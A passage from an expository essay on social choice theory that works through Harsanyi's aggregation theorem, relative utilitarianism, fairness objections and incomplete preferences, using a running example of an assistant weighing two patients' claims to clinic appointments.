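Gustafsson and Kowalczyk sketch a reply based on their Principle of Impartiality. They suggest that if everyone must have the same attitude to risks to their well-being, neutrality stands out because it favours neither caution nor recklessness. If everyone is neutral, VNM utilities measure welfare, and the observer is a utilitarian after all. But on this view a 50–50 gamble that either doubles a person's well-being or reduces it to zero is just as good for them as keeping what they have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk acknowledge, following Broome, that this seems implausible at first. They also call it incredible that everyone must have the same attitude to such risks, so a critic could take that uniformity as a reason to reject one of the premises instead.

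### The standpoint of the person judging

D'Aspremont and Mongin describe Harsanyi's moral observer as anyone who adopts a moral point of view and forms moral preferences distinct from their personal ones. Ana can want the early slot for herself and still judge that, morally, she and Ben count equally. Anonymity and the impartial observer are both meant to guide that judgement, but neither determines how far she should act on it. Karni and Safra modelled a person who gives some weight to both a personal preference and a sense of fairness.

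The arguments apply to an assistant only if it, too, is judging from a moral standpoint. An assistant that gives Ana three times Ben's weight could accept that they count equally from that standpoint and still choose on Ana's behalf. We can conclude that it must weigh them equally when it books the appointment only if we also assume that an assistant should act on the moral ranking even when its owner would prefer something else.

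## Fixing the weights by putting everyone on one scale

Anonymity leads to equal weights only once Ana and Ben are on a common scale, and so far we have assumed that their 0-to-1 scales are comparable. Relative utilitarianism makes that assumption a rule. It assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best, uses their preferences over lotteries to set the values in between, and adds up everyone's values. In the clinic, giving the early slot to Ana (x) or to Ben (y) scores 1, and giving both a middling slot (z) scores 1.3, so the assistant arranges z.

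Each person's weight in Harsanyi's formula is 1 divided by their range, the distance from their worst outcome to their best. (Someone who is indifferent between all the outcomes scores 0 throughout.) If Ben's utilities are on a scale ten times as large, the assistant divides them by ten, and nobody has to judge separately who gains more. Fleurbaey and Mongin point out that weights of this kind depend on the person's preferences as well as on who the person is, and therefore on which outcomes we ask about.

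### Weakening Arrow's condition

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived the rule from weakened versions of the axioms in Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives says that the social ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, objects that under this condition, the assistant in cases like the clinic would have to rank x, y and z the same way however good a compromise z is, because neither patient's order of the three changes.

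We can tell how strongly Ana prefers x to z only from how she compares them with something else, such as y. So any rule that uses strength of preference violates Arrow's condition. Dhillon and Mertens describe their main change as dropping the requirement that the social ranking ignore strength of preference.

They keep a much weaker condition, independence of redundant alternatives. An option is redundant if there is a lottery over the other options that everyone finds equally good. For example, if z were worth only 0.3 to Ana and 0.35 to Ben, both would be indifferent between z and a lottery with a 30% chance of x, a 35% chance of y and a 35% chance that all the slots lapse (e). If the patients then changed their minds about z but it stayed redundant, the assistant would have to keep the same ranking of e, x and y. At its actual values of 0.6 and 0.7, z is not redundant, because those values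 add up to 1.3 and no lottery over e, x and y gives the two patients more than 1 in total.

The other axioms include anonymity, a weak form of monotonicity, and continuity. Monotonicity means roughly that the social ranking moves in the same direction as people's preferences. In Brandl's version, if the assistant is indifferent between two lotteries and a person who was indifferent between all outcomes comes to prefer one of the lotteries, the assistant should then prefer it too.

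Continuity is harder to state, because relative utilitarianism violates the obvious version of it. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give an example much like this one. Suppose z is worth 0.5 to Ben and slightly more than 0.5 to Ana. The assistant then prefers z and is indifferent between x and y. If we put the assistant's own utilities on a 0-to-1 scale, z gets 1 and the others get 0, however small the difference between Ana's value and 0.5. But if z is worth exactly 0.5 to Ana too, the assistant is indifferent between all three. Dhillon and Mertens therefore use a more complicated version of continuity. Without it, Börgers and Choo explain, a person's weight could depend on how many other people have the same preferences.

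Börgers and Choo derive the same rule with a shorter argument. They consider the rate at which a planner trades one person's chance of their best outcome against another's, and assume that the rate for Ana and Ben depends only on Ana's and Ben's preferences. The planner therefore can't give someone extra weight for having unusual tastes. If there is a third patient, the assumption also implies that each person's weight depends only on their own preferences. We can get the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's by comparing each of them with the third patient. If that patient's preferences stay fixed, Ana's comparison depends only on her preferences and Ben's only on his.

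Independence of redundant alternatives then makes each weight a constant, so the planner can't reduce someone's weight for having bad taste. Anonymity makes the constants equal. The proof needs more than six times as many options as people. Börgers and Choo describe how a planner who satisfies these axioms would choose, without claiming that a planner ought to satisfy them.

### Peitler and Schlag's five axioms

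Peitler and Schlag stay closer to Arrow, and their version makes it easier to see what information the rule uses. They distinguish the menu, which contains the options now available, from the larger set of all possible options. A rule produces a social ranking of the menu for every menu and every profile. They start with five axioms:

- Rationality: the ranking of each menu satisfies the VNM axioms.
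- Strong Pareto.
- Anonymity: if people swap preferences with each other, the ranking stays the same.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking does not depend on anyone's preferences about options outside the menu.
- Menu independence: removing an option from the menu does not change the ranking of the others.

No rule satisfies all five, and the clinic example shows why. Suppose only x and z are on the menu. Ana prefers x and Ben prefers z, and the assistant may not consider their views of y. If Ana and Ben swap preferences, anonymity requires the ranking to stay the same. But swapping their preferences has the same effect as swapping the labels on x and z, which should reverse the ranking. (Peitler and Schlag use their other axioms to prove that labels don't matter, by adding duplicates of the options.) The assistant must therefore be indifferent between x and z. By the same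 argument, it is indifferent between y and z when only those two are available.

Menu independence implies that the assistant is still indifferent between all three options when they are on the menu together, so it is also indifferent between z and a coin toss between x and y. But both patients strictly prefer z to the toss, so the assistant violates strong Pareto.

Peitler and Schlag keep rationality, strong Pareto and anonymity, and argue that the other two axioms force a planner to ignore useful context. Their example against independence of irrelevant alternatives comes from the economist David Pearce. Someone has to choose between two plans for five kindergarten children. Plan A gives four of the children 1,001 toys each, and plan B gives them 1,000 each. The fifth child has a fatal illness and dies a terrifying death under plan A, but is cured under plan B. Four of the five children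 prefer plan A, but plan B is obviously better.

To explain why, Peitler and Schlag add four options that are possible but not on the menu. In each, one of the four healthy children dies and every other child gets 1,001 toys. Compared with dying, losing one toy is a tiny loss for a healthy child, while the fifth child's loss under plan A is enormous. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, we could not use this comparison.

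One objection to menu independence comes from Sen's example of a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. Whether a choice is fair to other people can likewise depend on what else is available.

### Two scales

To weaken either axiom, Peitler and Schlag need a test for which options may make a difference. They call an option comparable to a set of others if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set. In effect, nobody finds it better than the best of the others or worse than the worst of them. The lottery can differ from person to person, so a comparable option need not be redundant, though every redundant option is comparable. For example, z is comparable to x and y because each patient finds it as good as some lottery over the two, but no single lottery over x and y is as good as z for both patients.

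Peitler and Schlag then prove two theorems. In one, they keep independence of irrelevant alternatives and weaken menu independence so that it covers only the removal of comparable options. In the other, they keep menu independence and let the planner ignore preferences about options outside the menu only if those options are comparable to the rest. Both theorems give the same formula:

score of L = sum over all people i of (ui(L) − worsti) / (besti − worsti).

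The two rules differ in what "best" and "worst" mean. If we keep independence of irrelevant alternatives, they mean the person's best and worst options on the menu. Peitler and Schlag call this menu-contingent utilitarianism, and we can call it the menu rule. If we keep menu independence, they mean the person's best and worst among all possible options. This is setting-contingent utilitarianism, which we can call the setting rule.

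This is because only options at the ends of someone's range can change the scale, and the theorems differ in which options count. Suppose y is possible but not on the menu. The menu rule excludes it, so Ana's and Ben's scales run from x to z, and x and z tie at 1. If y becomes available, the scales stretch and z beats x by 1.3 to 1. The setting rule puts z ahead in both cases because it includes y whether or not anyone can choose it.

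The clinic also illustrates how Peitler and Schlag prove that the weights are equal. The argument about swapping labels shows that the assistant must be indifferent between x and y when only those two are on the menu. Adding z doesn't change this, because z is comparable. On the menu's 0-to-1 scales, Harsanyi's theorem implies that x's value is Ana's weight and y's value is Ben's, apart from a shared constant, so the two weights must be equal. Strong Pareto makes them positive.

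Some menus lack options like x and y, each of which is best for one person and worst for everyone else. The general proof therefore adds such options, finds the weights, and then removes the added options. This requires enough possible options. For two people, eight are enough, but with fewer than five, other rules also satisfy the axioms.

### A disaster that never happens

Suppose Ben has a severe allergy, and a mistake with his medication could leave him permanently disabled, though nobody is proposing this. Ben is indifferent between missing out on the early slot and a lottery with a 90% chance of getting it and a 10% chance of the disability. On his original scale, where missing out is 0 and the early slot is 1, the disability is therefore at −9, so his range is now 10 instead of 1. Suppose also that Ana would be no worse off if Ben were disabled than if she missed out, so her range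 stays at 1.

| Option | Ana | Ben, menu scale | Ben, all possible options | Total, menu rule | Total, setting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x: Ana gets the early slot | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| y: Ben gets the early slot | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z: each gets a middling slot | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.97 | 1.3 | 1.57 |

Under the menu rule z wins, but under the setting rule x wins, even though the assistant satisfies anonymity and has no reason to favour its owner. It makes the same choices as an assistant that uses the original scales and gives Ana ten times Ben's weight. A much smaller disaster would also have made x win, because x beats z whenever Ana's weight is more than 1.75 times Ben's, and this happens once Ben's range is more than 1.75 times its original size.

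If Ana could suffer an equally bad disaster, her values would become 1 for x, 0.9 for y and 0.96 for z. The totals would be 1.9, 1.9 and 1.93, and the assistant would choose z again. So whoever chooses which disasters count as possible can determine who gets the appointment.

Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who could tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice, and they recommend using only their two rules, with no compromises in between. This stops a planner from picking a few convenient options, but with the setting rule someone still has to say which options are possible. Some applications have natural limits. The possible prices for a product, for instance, might be all those at or above what it costs to make. There are no such obvious limits for an assistant that handles its owner's appointments, messages and money.

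The menu rule avoids the problem but gets the kindergarten example wrong. With only the two plans on the menu, each child gives 1 to the plan they prefer and 0 to the other, so plan A wins by 4 to 1 and the fifth child dies. Under the setting rule, plan A still scores 4, but plan B scores almost 5.

With two options, the menu rule is a majority vote, so its choices can form a cycle. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. If the group considers two options at a time, it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

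Peitler and Schlag recommend the setting rule for public policy, partly because policymakers often face a series of yes-or-no decisions that ought to be consistent. They recommend the menu rule for bargaining, where they think a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve together. The menu then contains only options at least as good for everyone as failing to agree, because nobody would accept anything worse for themselves. By this reasoning, an assistant negotiating with Ben's assistant over one appointment should use the menu rule, but an assistant that makes hundreds of such decisions should use the setting rule.

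### Other ways to choose a scale

Several other results lead to weights that depend on the range of a person's utility. In a 1998 paper, Edi Karni assumes that everyone has the same level of well-being at their best outcome, the same level at their worst, and the same level at any given mixture of the two. His rule divides each person's utility by its range.

In *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad* (2000), the economist Uzi Segal considers how to divide a stock of resources. His key assumption is that giving everything to one person is equally bad whoever that person is. Each person's weight is then 1 divided by the most utility they could get from the stock. If the stock is the clinic's appointments, Ben's allergy doesn't affect his weight, because it doesn't affect how much utility he could get from them.

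Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, need only one profile, as Harsanyi did. They measure how strongly Ana prefers one lottery to another by the distance between them on her 0-to-1 scale. Their impartiality axiom requires the social ranking to be indifferent when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. If Ana gains 0.2 and Ben loses 0.2, Harsanyi's formula gives 0.2·w1 − 0.2·w2 = 0, so the weights are equal.

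The proof assumes Independent Prospects, which guarantees that every pair of people has some conflict of this kind. Karni and Weymark present their result as a correction to d'Aspremont and Mongin, who thought that equal weights required comparing different profiles. The correction is right, but the result relies on the assumption that equal steps on the 0-to-1 scales are equally important for everyone, which Karni and Weymark acknowledge is a moral judgement.

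In 1970 Sen doubted that equalising everyone's range with a 0-to-1 scale was "fair", because other scales treat people just as symmetrically. For example, he suggested giving 0 to each person's worst option and making the utilities of all their options add up to 1. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* quotes this objection and defends equalising the variance of everyone's utilities instead. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it reflects where all of a person's options lie, not just the best and worst. The paper argues that equal variance is the most plausible way to give everyone "equal say". It uses the same method to compare moral theories when someone is unsure which one is true.

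In the clinic these alternatives make little difference. With x, y and z as the options, Sen's scale gives Ana about 1.06 times Ben's weight and equal variance gives her about 1.02 times his, so z wins either way. But equal variance doesn't solve the problem of the disaster. Adding the disaster as a fourth option raises Ana's weight to 9.8 times Ben's, almost as much as under the setting rule.

The paper's other proposal helps more. It averages over the menus that the decision-maker might face, weighting each by its probability. It doesn't use a single menu, because that produces circular choices like those above, and it doesn't count all conceivable options equally. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the assistant will face a menu that includes Ben's disaster, and that it otherwise faces x, y and z. Ben's expected range is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09, and Ana's is 1. Equalising these ranges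 gives Ana only 1.09 times Ben's weight, so z wins. The disaster would change the choice only if its chance of appearing on the menu were above about 8%. However, the assistant now needs to estimate these chances, and its estimates affect whose interests prevail.

All this assumes people report their preferences honestly. The forum post *comparing utilities* notes that equalising ranges encourages people to exaggerate by moving everything towards 0 or 1. If Ana claims that a middling slot is no better for her than missing out, z drops to 0.7, while x and y tie at 1. If the assistant breaks ties in its owner's favour, she gets the early slot.

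Under equal variance, the same claim increases the variance of her reported utilities, which lowers her weight to about 0.89 times Ben's, so he gets the early slot. But the post also cites a voting theory specialist's warning that equal variance encourages particularly harmful strategic voting when people disagree about who is likely to win. Another post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, states that no such method is immune to lying if it always picks Pareto-optimal options and isn't a dictatorship.

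### When one person has little at stake

The main objection to relative utilitarianism is that it counts a person with little at stake as much as one with a lot. Suppose Ana is in severe pain, while Ben just likes to get his appointments over with early. Their preferences over lotteries on x, y and z could be the same as before. The menu rule would then arrange z, even if everyone agreed that the early slot would do Ana ten times as much good as it would do Ben.

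Karni and Weymark reply that we should treat people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. They take this from the economist Lionel Robbins, who in 1938 called it an ethical principle rather than a scientific finding. They accept that if there were an objective measure of well-being, their rule would generally not add up people's well-being on that measure. But a rule that did would favour people with greater capacity for well-being, which they see as a possible reason not to use it.

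This is a reasonable answer if the worry is that some people feel everything more intensely than others. It doesn't help much with Ana's pain, because Ben would presumably suffer just as much if he had her condition. The difference between them is in what this menu offers each of them.

A longer list of options does help. Suppose we add the possibility that Ben has Ana's condition and goes untreated, and that this is as much worse for him than missing the early slot as the medication disaster was. His range again becomes ten times as large, and the setting rule gives Ana the early slot. This seems right, because the longer list shows how little Ben has at stake. In the allergy case, the same arithmetic lowered Ben's weight because he had more to fear than Ana did. The setting rule therefore works best if the list contains the same kinds of good and bad outcomes for everyone. Karni and Weymark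 acknowledge a similar weakness in their own rule, under which adding one option that a single person likes best can reverse the ranking of two others. They call this arguably unsatisfactory.

Peitler and Schlag apply the setting rule to a case where the stakes are in dollars. A firm with no production costs sells to equal numbers of students and adults. If it can charge them different prices, students pay $20 and adults $35. If it has to charge everyone the same price, it charges $30. Economists usually compare such policies by consumer surplus, which is how much more buyers would have been willing to pay than they did.

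| Policy | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Students, 0-to-1 scale | Adults, 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Single price | $2,500 | $80,000 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The single price gives buyers $11,250 more surplus in total, but the setting rule favours charging the two groups different prices. The rule measures each group's surplus against what the group would get if the product were free, so a dollar for a student counts about six times as much as a dollar for an adult. The students' loss of $7,500 therefore outweighs the adults' gain of $18,750. If students made up less than about 29% of the buyers, the rule would favour the single price.

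Someone who thinks a dollar does everyone the same amount of good will see this as a mistake. Peitler and Schlag answer that the usual case for consumer surplus relies on the winners being able to compensate the losers. The adults could pay the students more than $7,500 and still be better off, but nobody makes them pay, so the students are worse off. If the adults did pay, the setting rule would favour the single price too, because both groups would be better off.

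## What happens if a premise is given up

So far we have assumed a weighted sum and looked for the right weights. The sum follows from Harsanyi's premises, but critics have rejected several of them. The alternative to the sum depends on which premise they drop.

### One slot for two patients

The best-known objection, from Diamond (1967), is to independence as a condition on the social ranking. In his example, two people have equal claims to one indivisible good. Suppose a clinic has one early slot left, and an assistant can either book it for Ana or toss a coin between Ana and Ben. Booking it for Ana gives her a utility of 1 and Ben 0. The toss gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. The total is 1 either way, so an assistant that weights them equally is indifferent. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

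With an owner weight of w, giving the slot to Ana scores w, giving it to Ben scores 1, and the toss scores halfway between, so no choice of weights ranks the toss above both.

Harsanyi replied first that birth had already been a fair lottery over who would be Ana, which Grant and colleagues dispute. His second reply was that people who choose for society must meet the same standards of rationality as everyone else, including independence. Sen answered that this assumes the point at issue, because the example tests whether rationality requires independence. Mongin and Pivato mention a similar case by the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one present and two children and would rather draw lots than pick a child. Machina thinks her preference is rationally defensible, although expected utility theory cannot account for it.

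Sen had at first been more critical of the example. He observed that it depends on comparing how well off people are, whereas a weighted sum requires only comparisons of gains. For instance, the slot might benefit both patients equally, but Ana might be so ill that she would be worse off with it than Ben would be without it. Booking it for her outright then seems fair.

Statewise dominance, a much weaker condition than independence, also implies indifference between the toss and the outright booking. Under this condition, one lottery is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good however the coin lands. On heads, the toss gives Ana the slot, as the outright booking does. On tails, it gives Ben the slot, which is equally good if the patients count equally, so the two options tie. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, reports an earlier finding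 that a weighted sum still follows if statewise dominance replaces independence and the Pareto condition stays. Someone who prefers the toss and accepts Pareto must reject both independence and statewise dominance.

### A sum with products and squares

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, do reject both. They keep Harsanyi's other premises, with strong Pareto as the Pareto condition, and replace independence with two axioms about lotteries L and M that are socially equally good:

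- Mixture symmetry: a 1/3 chance of L and a 2/3 chance of M is as good as a 2/3 chance of L and a 1/3 chance of M, and likewise for any other pair of probabilities.
- Randomisation preference: if someone strictly prefers L and someone else strictly prefers M, a 50–50 mixture of the two is better than either.

They prove that these conditions hold exactly when some quadratic function of people's expected utilities represents the social ranking. The function must rise with each person's utility. It must also be strictly quasi-concave, which means that if two different utility vectors are equally good, the vector halfway between them is better. If a and b are Ana's and Ben's expected utilities, the general form is

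W = c1·a + c2·b + c3·a² + c4·b² + c5·a·b.

A simple example of the new kind of formula is a + b + a·b, which gives each outright booking a score of 1 and the toss a score of 1.25. Harsanyi's formula has only the first two terms.

The function is quadratic because of mixture symmetry. As the assistant shifts probability from x (the slot for Ana) to y (the slot for Ben), the value of a quadratic function follows a parabola. Since x and y are equally good, the parabola has the same height at both ends and is symmetric about its middle, so a 1/3 chance of x scores the same as a 2/3 chance. Other functions can have this symmetry between x and y, but only quadratic functions, or functions that give the same ranking as a quadratic one, have it between every pair of equally good lotteries.

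This formula still has weights, but they depend on what each patient expects to get. Starting from x, a small gain for Ben adds twice as much to a + b + a·b as an equal gain for Ana, while starting from y, Ana's gain adds twice as much as Ben's. Nascimento mentions a related result by McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, who show that under smoothness assumptions, a ranking that violates independence and Pareto can still resemble a weighted sum locally. The assistant must also choose five coefficients instead of two.

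Epstein and Segal accept symmetry for two equally good lotteries but reject it for three because, in their view, the third lottery upsets the balance between the other two. Under the three-lottery condition, if three lotteries are equally good, we can swap the chances of any two and leave the third alone without making the result better or worse. Suppose the first lottery is x and the other two are both y. A coin toss between x and y can be written as a 50% chance of x, no chance of the first y and a 50% chance of the second y. Swapping the first two chances gives y for certain, so the coin toss would be no better than y.

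Suppose Ana wins the toss. If the assistant still ranks a toss above booking the slot for her, it should toss again, and it will never book anything. Zuber notes that those who drop statewise dominance for the sake of fair chances face this kind of inconsistency over time. The assistant could consider that Ben has already had his chance, but then its ranking of the remaining options depends on what might have happened earlier.

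### Fair chances and fair results

A coin toss for one slot gives the patients equal chances but unequal results. Economists call a concern for chances ex ante and a concern for results ex post. The rule that protects the worse-off patient has an ex ante version, which compares the patients' expected utilities, and an ex post version, which compares their utilities in each result before averaging across results.

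Mongin and Pivato take an example of the conflict from the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico. One policy gives Ana a utility of 3 and Ben a utility of 1. Another gives 4 to the winner of a coin toss and 0 to the loser. The second policy is more equal ex ante, because both patients have an expected utility of 2, but it always ends with a larger gap. An assistant with equal weights is indifferent, since the total is always 4. Adler and Sanchirico favour the ex post view. They observe that it typically supports putting more resources into preventing pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters, which pose a small risk to everyone but harm a few people severely.

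Ex post equality can even conflict with what everyone wants. Suppose one coin toss leaves the loser with a utility of 9 and the winner with 81, and another leaves them with 25 and 64. Ana and Ben both prefer the first toss, because each expects 45 from it and 44.5 from the second. But an assistant that favors equality might score each result by adding the square roots of the utilities. Whoever wins, the first toss then scores 3 + 9 = 12 and the second scores 5 + 8 = 13, so the assistant ranks the second higher.

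Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, proposes a rule that ranks the second toss higher. For each possible result, we find the utility level that would be just as good as that result if everyone had it. With the square-root score, this level is 36 for the first toss (6 + 6 = 12) and 42.25 for the second (6.5 + 6.5 = 13). We then average these levels, weighting each by its probability. Ranking by these averages satisfies the VNM axioms, so the rule gives up only the Pareto condition.

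It's reasonable to overrule Ana and Ben here, because they agree only while neither knows who will lose. Once the coin has landed, the loser would rather have had 25 than 9. Fleurbaey's rule still respects unanimous strict preferences both when nobody faces any risk and when everyone is sure to end up equally well off. According to Mongin and Pivato, only rules of this form do this and also satisfy statewise dominance.

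In 1997, Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler suggested a compromise that responds to both kinds of fairness. It uses several sets of weights, which can differ between patients and between heads and tails, and scores each lottery with whichever set gives it the lowest average. Mongin and Pivato give an example with four sets, two that put 70% of the weight on Ana and two that put 70% on Ben.

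The table compares these rules on three options: the outright booking, the coin toss for one slot, and the other clinic's offer, which gives both patients a slot on heads and neither a slot on tails. Scores can be compared only within a row.

| Rule | Slot for Ana | Toss for one slot | Both get slots or neither does | Premise it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
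| a + b + a·b | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | Independence |
| Average of equal equivalents (square roots) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Pareto indifference |
| Lowest of four weighted averages | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Both |

Ana and Ben are indifferent between the last two options, so only a rule that violates Pareto indifference can favour the one that treats them alike. Fleurbaey's rule favours that option, but it doesn't resolve Diamond's complaint, because it still ranks the toss for one slot equal to the outright booking. The compromise ranks both pairs as an egalitarian would. However, Mongin and Pivato find it unclear how to choose its sets of weights, which is a harder version of the original problem of choosing weights.

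### When some comparisons have no answer

Harsanyi's premises require the assistant to rank every pair of lotteries, even if it has no idea how to weigh Ana against Ben. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop this requirement for individuals as well as for the decision-maker. Their reasons are that people are sometimes unable to decide, and that others may know a person's preferences only in part, even if those preferences are definite.

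Without completeness, a set of VNM utilities represents a person's preferences. They find one lottery at least as good as another only if every utility in the set gives it at least as high an expected value. Suppose Ana can't decide how good a middling slot (z) is, and any utility from 0.2 to 0.9 seems reasonable to her. She prefers z to a lottery with a 10% chance of x and a 90% chance of y, but she can't rank z against a coin toss between x and y.

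Danan and colleagues assume that if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the decision-maker. Apart from a technical condition, this is equivalent to requiring that each utility in the decision-maker's set be a weighted sum of individual utilities, one from each person's set, with no negative weights. If they assume only Pareto indifference, the sum can include two utilities from each person's set, possibly different, with one counted positively and the other negatively.

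The decision-maker's ranking can also be incomplete when everyone else's is complete, and then only the weights vary. Suppose Ana's utility for z is again 0.6 and the assistant accepts any weight from 1 to 3 for the owner. It ranks one option above another only if that option has the higher weighted sum of utilities at every weight in this range.

| Owner weight | x: early slot for Ana | y: early slot for Ben | z: a middling slot each |
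|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |

The scores change at a steady rate between the two rows, so z beats y at every weight in the range, and the assistant can rule out y. But z beats x at a weight of 1 and loses to x at 3, with the break-even weight at 1.75, so x and z stay unranked.

Having no ranking between x and z is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the middling slots will fall through and nobody will get anything. An assistant that was indifferent between x and z would then choose x. An assistant with a range of weights would still have no ranking, because the riskier version of z beats x by 1.17 to 1 at a weight of 1 and loses by 2.25 to 3 at a weight of 3. This second assistant has to be careful about switching between options. If it treats unranked options as interchangeable, it could give up z for x and then x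 for the riskier version of z, which is worse than z at every weight.

A wider range of weights leaves more pairs of lotteries unranked. At the extreme, the assistant accepts all nonnegative weights and ranks two lotteries only when Ana and Ben agree about them. Danan and colleagues also show that weights and utilities can't always be separated. For instance, if Ben is unsure of his preferences, the assistant might give him a high weight when it uses one of his utilities and a low weight when it uses another.

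Their theorem lets the decision-maker rank options that someone else is undecided about. Suppose Ana again accepts any utility from 0.2 to 0.9 for z, and the assistant uses only 0.2, with equal weights. It scores z at 0.9 and the coin toss between x and y at 1, so it prefers the toss, even though Ben prefers z and Ana is undecided. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, rule this out by also requiring that the decision-maker find L at least as good as M only if at least one person does.

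They assume that there are two outcomes that every utility in every person's set strictly ranks in the same order, such as z and e (letting all the slots lapse). The principle then holds exactly when the decision-maker's set contains a weighted sum for every combination of individual utilities. So the assistant's set must include a sum in which Ana's utility for z is 0.9. z scores higher than the toss on that sum, whatever the weights, so the assistant can no longer prefer the toss.

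This seems a good way to prevent an assistant from choosing whichever reading of its owner's wishes suits it. But the assistant then has to share its owner's indecision. If it had a complete ranking, it would have a single utility, and its utilities for e, x and y would fix Ana's weight. The same sum could then match both 0.2 and 0.9 for z only if that weight were zero, so an assistant that ranked everything could satisfy the principle only by ignoring Ana.

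### Nearly respecting unanimity

An assistant may also depart slightly from Pareto by occasionally going against a unanimous preference. If it still satisfies the VNM axioms and its violations are no larger than ε, then by Nascimento's theorem some weighted sum of individual utilities, with nonnegative weights, stays within ε/2 of the assistant's utility. With finitely many outcomes, if ε is the size of the worst violation, no such sum comes closer than ε/2.

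We can use this to measure how far Fleurbaey's rule is from a weighted sum. With square roots, the rule scores e at 0, x and y at 0.25 each, and z at about 0.65. The worst violation is between a lottery that yields z with probability 10/13 and e otherwise, and one that yields x with probability 6/13 and y otherwise. Both patients are indifferent between the two lotteries, but the rule scores the first at 0.50 and the second at 0.25. So ε is about 0.25, and the nearest weighted sum, which gives each patient a weight of 0.5, is off by as much as 0.125. That is almost a fifth of the distance between the worst and best outcomes, so a concern for equality is a sizeable departure from a weighted sum here.

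If ε is small, the weighted sum predicts the assistant's choices well, because the assistant ranks two lotteries in the same order as the sum does whenever their sums differ by more than ε. If ε is as large as the assistant's whole range of utilities, the theorem is uninformative, because a constant that gives both patients zero weight would fit just as well.

Even a small ε does not guarantee Ben any particular weight. An assistant that copies Ana's preferences violates strong Pareto, but its utility always stays within 0.005 of a weighted sum that gives Ben a weight of 0.01, plus a suitable constant. Nascimento gives a similar example and acknowledges that his approximate version of strong Pareto can be too permissive.

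He also considers an assistant that may override unanimous preferences if they are slight. It has to follow them only when each person's gain reaches that person's threshold. The bound then depends on each person's threshold multiplied by their weight, so we would have to decide how a slight preference of Ana's compares with one of Ben's.

### Putting the owner first

Continuity matters most for an assistant that always puts its owner first, like the earlier one that follows Ana and consults Ben only to break ties. This ordering is called lexical priority because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.

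Lexical priority satisfies strong Pareto. If both patients find L at least as good as M and at least one strictly prefers it, the assistant ranks L above M, because it follows Ana unless she is indifferent, and then it follows Ben. Lexical priority also satisfies independence, because mixing the same third lottery into L and M shrinks the differences in Ana's and Ben's expected utilities by the same factor and leaves their signs unchanged. The ranking is also complete and transitive.

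But the assistant's ranking isn't continuous. The assistant ranks x above y because of Ana, and y above e because of Ben. Continuity therefore requires some mixture of x and e to rank below y. Yet any mixture with a positive chance of x gives Ana more than 0, so it ranks above y.

No VNM utility can represent this ranking. If W were one, then p·W(x) + (1 − p)·W(e) would be larger than W(y) for every positive p. As p approaches 0, the left side approaches W(e), so W(e) would have to be at least as large as W(y). But the assistant ranks y above e. Instead of one weighted sum, the assistant uses two in order, the first with weights of 1 and 0 and the second with weights of 0 and 1. No finite owner weight produces the same ranking. With a weight of 1,000, the assistant would prefer y to a mixture of x and e if the chance of x were below 1 in 1,000.

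Ben benefits only from exact ties, which may be rare. We might therefore tell the assistant to treat differences of up to 0.05 in Ana's expected utility as ties, but its ranking would then no longer be transitive. Consider three lotteries:

| Lottery | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 8% chance of x, otherwise e | 0.08 | 0 |
| 4% chance of x, 50% chance of y, otherwise e | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| y for certain | 0 | 1 |

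The assistant prefers the second lottery to the first and the third to the second, because each time the difference for Ana is small enough to ignore and Ben gains. But it prefers the first to the third, because a difference of 0.08 for Ana is too large to ignore. With a large but finite owner weight, the assistant avoids this cycle but sometimes gives up a small chance for Ana in return for a large gain for Ben.

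## When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that Ana and Ben attach the same probabilities to a lottery's outcomes. This is reasonable for a coin toss, but an assistant also has to make decisions that depend on things like whether a doctor will run late or a treatment will work, and people often disagree about how likely these are.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to such questions. A person who satisfies his axioms has a utility for each outcome and a personal probability for each event, and prefers the option with the higher expected utility by those probabilities. An assistant that blends Ana's and Ben's probabilities and adds up their utilities as before can't, in general, respect everything they agree on.

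### The same choice for opposite reasons

Suppose the assistant will make the booking on Monday morning, after seeing whether it is raining. Neither patient cares about the weather. Ana thinks the chance of rain is 80%, and Ben thinks it is 20%. The assistant proposes a rain plan, under which the early slot goes to Ana if it rains (x) and to Ben if it stays dry (y). Ana and Ben each expect 0.8 from this plan, so both prefer it to a middling slot each (z), which is worth 0.6 to Ana and 0.7 to Ben.

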